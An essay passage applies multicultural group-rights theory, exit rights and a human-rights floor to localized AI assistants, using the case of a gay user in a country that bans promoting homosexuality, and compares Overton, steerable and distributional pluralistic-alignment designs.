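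Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, distinguishes two kinds of group rights. External protections, which he accepts, reduce a group's vulnerability to the economic and political power of the larger society. Internal restrictions, which he rejects, limit what the group's own members may do. On this view, a country may fund a model in its own language or require foreign companies to support that language, but it may not stop its citizens from reading that some people think homosexuality is acceptable.

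Feminist critics reply that the same measure can protect a community from outsiders and let its leaders restrict its own members. If a state respects a Native community's right to govern itself, the community's leaders may use that right to enforce membership rules that discriminate against women. Similarly, a ministry that wins control of the assistant in its schools also controls what the assistant tells a gay pupil. Halley points out in *Culture Constrains* that policies to preserve a culture often focus on children, because children absorb the culture they are raised in. One solution is to attach conditions, such as granting self-government only to communities that accept a bill of rights. For a school assistant, a similar condition might be that pupils can always get accurate health information and learn that other views exist.

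Susan Moller Okin, a feminist philosopher, argued that group rights can harm women because many cultures give men control over them. In Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women*, she observes that declared human rights are rights against states, while the men who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers. The gay man may also have more to fear from his brothers than from the police. An assistant that had learned to value family openness might encourage him to tell them he is gay, but it should first ask whether he would be safe. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take a full part in negotiating group rights. A citizens' assembly that writes rules for a national model should likewise include gay people, but no gay person could safely speak in one where the law bans promoting homosexuality.

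In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh objects to making minority communities reform before they can have group rights, as Okin seems to want. He calls this impractical, dangerous and counterproductive, partly because nobody can measure gender inequality precisely enough to decide which communities qualify. He also thinks Okin overlooks how people use a tradition to change it. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. A devout gay man may likewise want to keep his religion and challenge it from within. An assistant whose answers assumed he must choose between his faith and his sexuality would be imposing values on him too.

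Green (1995) argues in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* that if a group deserves protection because a more powerful majority can outvote it, its internal minorities deserve protection for the same reason, and they are usually weaker still. This argument is hard to answer for a government that claims protection from American influence while denying protection to weaker groups within its own country.

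Defenders of group autonomy reply that outsiders who force reform on a group have often oppressed it, and that their pressure can make local reformers look like foreign agents. Formerly colonised countries have good reason to take this seriously. But in some of these countries, the laws against homosexuality that a government defends as local culture may themselves be colonial imports. Britain criminalised sex between men in Section 377 of its 1860 penal code for India, and similar laws spread through its empire. India's own Supreme Court ended the ban for consenting adults in 2018.

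Much of this debate assumes that either the state intervenes or the individual leaves. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that this choice is too narrow because it overlooks the state's own role in making some group members vulnerable. In the gay man's case, the ban on promotion strengthens his father's position in any family argument because it silences everyone who might take the son's side. Repealing it would help the son without sending officials into the home or making him leave.

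### The right to leave

Chandran Kukathas takes the opposite view from Kymlicka. He would give minority groups no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, because members who object can leave, according to *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003), a review of Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago*. Kukathas thinks the state should keep the peace between groups, not improve them.

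*Beyond exit rights* (Weinstock, 2005) sets out the reasoning behind this widely held view. If a woman stays in a group that treats her harshly when nothing objectively prevents her from leaving, the state should conclude that she values membership more than an end to the treatment. This inference holds only if she could really leave. Kukathas accepts that his position tolerates communities that keep children illiterate or deny them conventional medicine. Such children will find it hard to leave when they grow up.

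Conservative communities give women some place, even if a subordinate one, but according to Levy (2005), in *Sexual orientation, exit and refuge*, they often give gay people none. Gay members may then have no hope of reforming the group from within, which makes the right to leave more important. But leaving only helps if they have somewhere safe to go. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, also treats the right to leave as dependent on both the group a person leaves and the society she enters.

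Applied to AI, Kukathas's argument would allow a church to build an assistant that tells its members homosexuality is a sin, as long as they can stop using it. It wouldn't allow a state to make everyone use such an assistant, because a state that keeps out of moral questions has no reason to build one. People can also leave a church far more easily than a country.

The gay man could stop using the national assistant without leaving his country, but each alternative has its own problems.

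Some companies offer the same assistant almost everywhere, and a dissenter could use this global version to avoid the ministry's preferences. But OpenAI plans to adapt even its global ChatGPT to local law, so the ban on promotion would still apply there. A government can also block the global version.

A dissenter could download an open model and run it offline, so no company would have a record of their questions. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want communities to be free to "fork and exit", meaning to copy a model, change it and go their own way. They expect most such experiments to use open models. An organised minority might have the skill and money to adapt a model. Someone with an old phone could run only a small model, if any, and small models know less and follow instructions about values less reliably.

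Dissenters who don't read English can't leave the national model if the best alternative works well only in English. People whose language only the national model handles well will find it hardest to leave.

Russia's sovereign and national models must keep their answers in the country. In 2023, Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. In a country like this, a question about being gay could become evidence against the person who asked it. They might also commit an offence by using software that hides their location to reach a foreign assistant.

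These obstacles undermine the inference that Weinstock describes. If most people keep using the national assistant, a minister can't conclude that they like its answers, because some of them have no safe alternative. Even if leaving were easy, it would help only the people who left. The most dissatisfied users would leave and stop complaining, so the developers would have less reason to change the assistant.

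### A human-rights floor

A human-rights floor is a set of individual rights that local adaptation may not override. It protects people who can't leave or win a vote. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for one in AI in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They observe that AI ethics research, most of it done in the West, tends to assume agreement about values without stating what they are. They propose starting explicitly from human rights, which people in many cultures recognise and can build on for particular settings.

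They borrow the idea of rights as a "morality of the depths" from the philosopher Henry Shue. For Shue, a right is a justified demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of something, such as physical security, against standard threats. A floor therefore only has to cover the harms that people most need protection from, and can leave other moral questions to users, communities and legislatures.

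Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is especially relevant to dissenters. It protects everyone's right to hold opinions without interference, and to seek, receive and share information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". States may restrict expression only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

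Article 27, reprinted in Minority Rights Group (1991), bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language with other members of their group. A Kurdish speaker or a member of a minority faith can invoke it, but gay people as such cannot. If the gay man belongs to a religious minority, Article 27 protects his worship but doesn't help him against leaders of his faith who condemn him. Like gay people, most people who disagree with their country's majority, including a Georgian who rejects the duty to take in her father, have to rely instead on Article 19 and other rights that belong to everyone.

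The exception for morals could make Article 19 useless to him, because his government will say that the ban on promotion protects morals. The Human Rights Committee has narrowed the exception by requiring that limits based on morals not derive from a single tradition alone. In *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* (2012), it found that Russia had violated Article 19 by fining a woman for displaying posters near a school, including one that declared homosexuality normal. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), it found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy. The Committee can't enforce its findings, so they are more useful as a standard for companies than as protection from a hostile government.

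Prabhakaran and colleagues apply human rights to companies through the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which expect companies to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that their products pose to people's rights. For the gay man's assistant, this would reasonably mean that:

- it states the law and public opinion accurately, and says so when it has to leave something out;
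- it lets him read the arguments that homosexuality is acceptable;
- it doesn't encourage violence against him or pass his questions to the police.

The human rights floor does not entitle a gay user to hear that being gay is fine. Article 19 protects preachers who call homosexuality a sin as well as people who disagree with them, so a religious assistant could still tell its users that homosexuality is wrong. Rodrigues (2014), in *Liberalism and Multiculturalism*, lists a broader set of interests that gay people have within minority groups, including family life, psychological integrity and a part in the group's cultural life. A floor that covered psychological integrity might forbid a public assistant from telling a frightened gay teenager that he is depraved, even if most of the country thought so.

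### Are human rights Western?

Relativists object that a practice that violates human rights in one society may be lawful and proper in another. Other critics see human rights as a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western governments have sometimes used human-rights claims strategically. But they point out that the committee that drafted the 1948 Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that many newly independent countries influenced the 1966 covenants. People have since invoked human rights to oppose authoritarian governments and resist foreign interference, for example in the Arab Spring and in Indigenous movements.

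The political scientist Jack Donnelly calls human rights relatively universal. In his view, they are a minimal response to values that most cultures share and to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere. This is a better reply to objections about where human rights came from than a list of the drafters' nationalities, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether people need it now. A state that can read its citizens' messages is dangerous whatever its traditions are, so protections against it don't have to come from those traditions.

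However, the right the gay man most needs, equal treatment, has the weakest cross-cultural support. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, and most people in his country would reject equal treatment for him. *Gay Rights as Universal Human Rights*, a chapter of a book on gay rights and the British Empire, acknowledges that the right to gay love is recent and defends it by appealing to equal dignity, a moral argument that doesn't depend on how many people accept it. A company that wants only widely accepted rights in its floor can protect his access to information and his physical safety, but to protect him as an equal it has to take a side on a disputed moral question.

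Laukkonen and colleagues suggest choosing values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism, but they admit that some traditions reject even these. When values directly conflict, they write, designing AI is an "inescapable exercise in normative choice".

Kymlicka (1998) argues in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* that individual rights aren't enough to protect minorities. After the Second World War, the United Nations replaced the League of Nations' protections for particular minorities with rights for every individual. But a state can respect those rights and still overwhelm a minority by encouraging settlers to move into the minority's homeland. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic states defended such settlement by citing their right to move freely within the Soviet Union. Kymlicka wants to add minority rights, such as language rights, but keep human rights, because without them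 the powerful can mistreat weaker members of their own communities.

For AI, the gap he describes is mostly about language. A government could let everyone use any assistant and still spend its whole budget on a model in the majority's language. Nobody would have censored the minority, but its members would have to switch languages to get good answers. Guaranteeing a minimum set of individual rights would not prevent this, so governments would also need to commit separately to minority languages.

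The floor can also harm the person it protects. If a government demands an assistant that never presents homosexuality as acceptable, a company that refuses may have to leave the market, and a gay man there may be left with the national model. If the company stays and marks what it omits, he gets a worse answer but knows that it is incomplete. Staying seems better for him as long as the notice is honest and the company doesn't give his questions to the government. If it would have to, he is safer without the assistant.

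### Three ways to build a model that allows for disagreement

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three designs for models that serve people with different values. They write x for the user's question and y for an answer:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers to x. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
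- **Steerable pluralism:** the model receives x and an attribute a, such as a religion or school of thought, and answers in a way that faithfully reflects a.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each y as often as a chosen population G does.

An Overton model would give the gay man both the case against homosexuality and the case for accepting it. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and possibly requiring a minimum level of support. If the designer surveys only the man's country and sets the minimum at 25%, the accepting answer is excluded, because only 20% hold it. A 10% minimum would keep it, but either minimum would exclude a view held by 3%, so this method protects large minorities better than lone dissenters. Their definition also allows answers that have some evidence behind them, however unpopular,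 which is a better rule for someone with good arguments but few allies.

Presenting every view can also create false balance by making a weak position look as strong as its rival. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has or how certain it is, but support and certainty are different. An assistant should tell the gay man that 80% of people in his country disapprove, without suggesting that they are 80% likely to be right.

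One way to build such a model is to combine models representing different communities and use another model to summarise their views, as an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, did. This suits an organised minority that can supply its own model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives directly, so the developer's training data determines which perspectives appear.

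Ordinary post-training may already push models in this direction, although it makes their survey answers less varied. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) attributes most of the apparent loss of variety in longer responses to trained models dropping irrelevant and unhelpful material and combining points that the base model would have spread over several answers. A model that gives less varied answers to multiple-choice questions may therefore still mention several views in a paragraph, though not necessarily unpopular moral ones.

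A steerable model would let the gay man ask for an answer from, say, a liberal Muslim perspective. This suits him best if he knows the option exists and can use it safely. But the developer or the state decides which attributes to allow, and either could leave out the one he wants. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes, and a model that can imitate a Muslim and a gay man separately may still imitate a gay Muslim badly.

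The person who chooses a model's values may not be the person who uses it. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. This would give parents more choice, but a gay fifteen-year-old whose parents bought the package would get answers shaped by their choice. Halley's point about children applies to families as much as to schools.

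A distributional model would tell the gay man that homosexuality is wrong in about four out of five answers. If he asked five separate times, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that every answer said so. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) describes other problems with this design. Someone must choose the population, which could be the world, the country or a marginalised group. Existing opinion may also reflect old inequalities, which the model would then reproduce.

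Each design takes something from the majority as well:

| Design | What the gay man gets | What it costs the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Both cases, if his view passes the test for "reasonable" | Its view becomes one of several, and answers get longer |
| User steers | The perspective he picks, if it is on offer | Control over what other people read |
| In proportion to the population | Acceptance in one answer out of five | An answer it rejects, one time in five |

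The Overton design would be hardest on parents in the majority, because an assistant would tell their children that some people reject what the family teaches. That is a real loss for parents who want to pass on their faith, though they can still explain why they disagree. Steering is easier on them because they can choose their own perspective, but some people would then never read a good argument against their own views.

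Protecting minority judgements in training may do the majority little harm. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Training on every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority's rating of each answer. But about three people rated each answer, so the full set had about three times as many ratings, which may explain part of the gain. The study measured toxicity, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but a country's majority might care more about whether the model endorses its morality.

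An assistant could also combine the designs by telling the gay man what share of people hold each view, setting out the arguments, and letting him ask for more from any perspective. That would serve him in most countries where people disapprove of homosexuality. Where the law forbids showing the accepting view at all, a company cannot openly use any of these designs, and the most it can lawfully give him may be a notice that something is missing.
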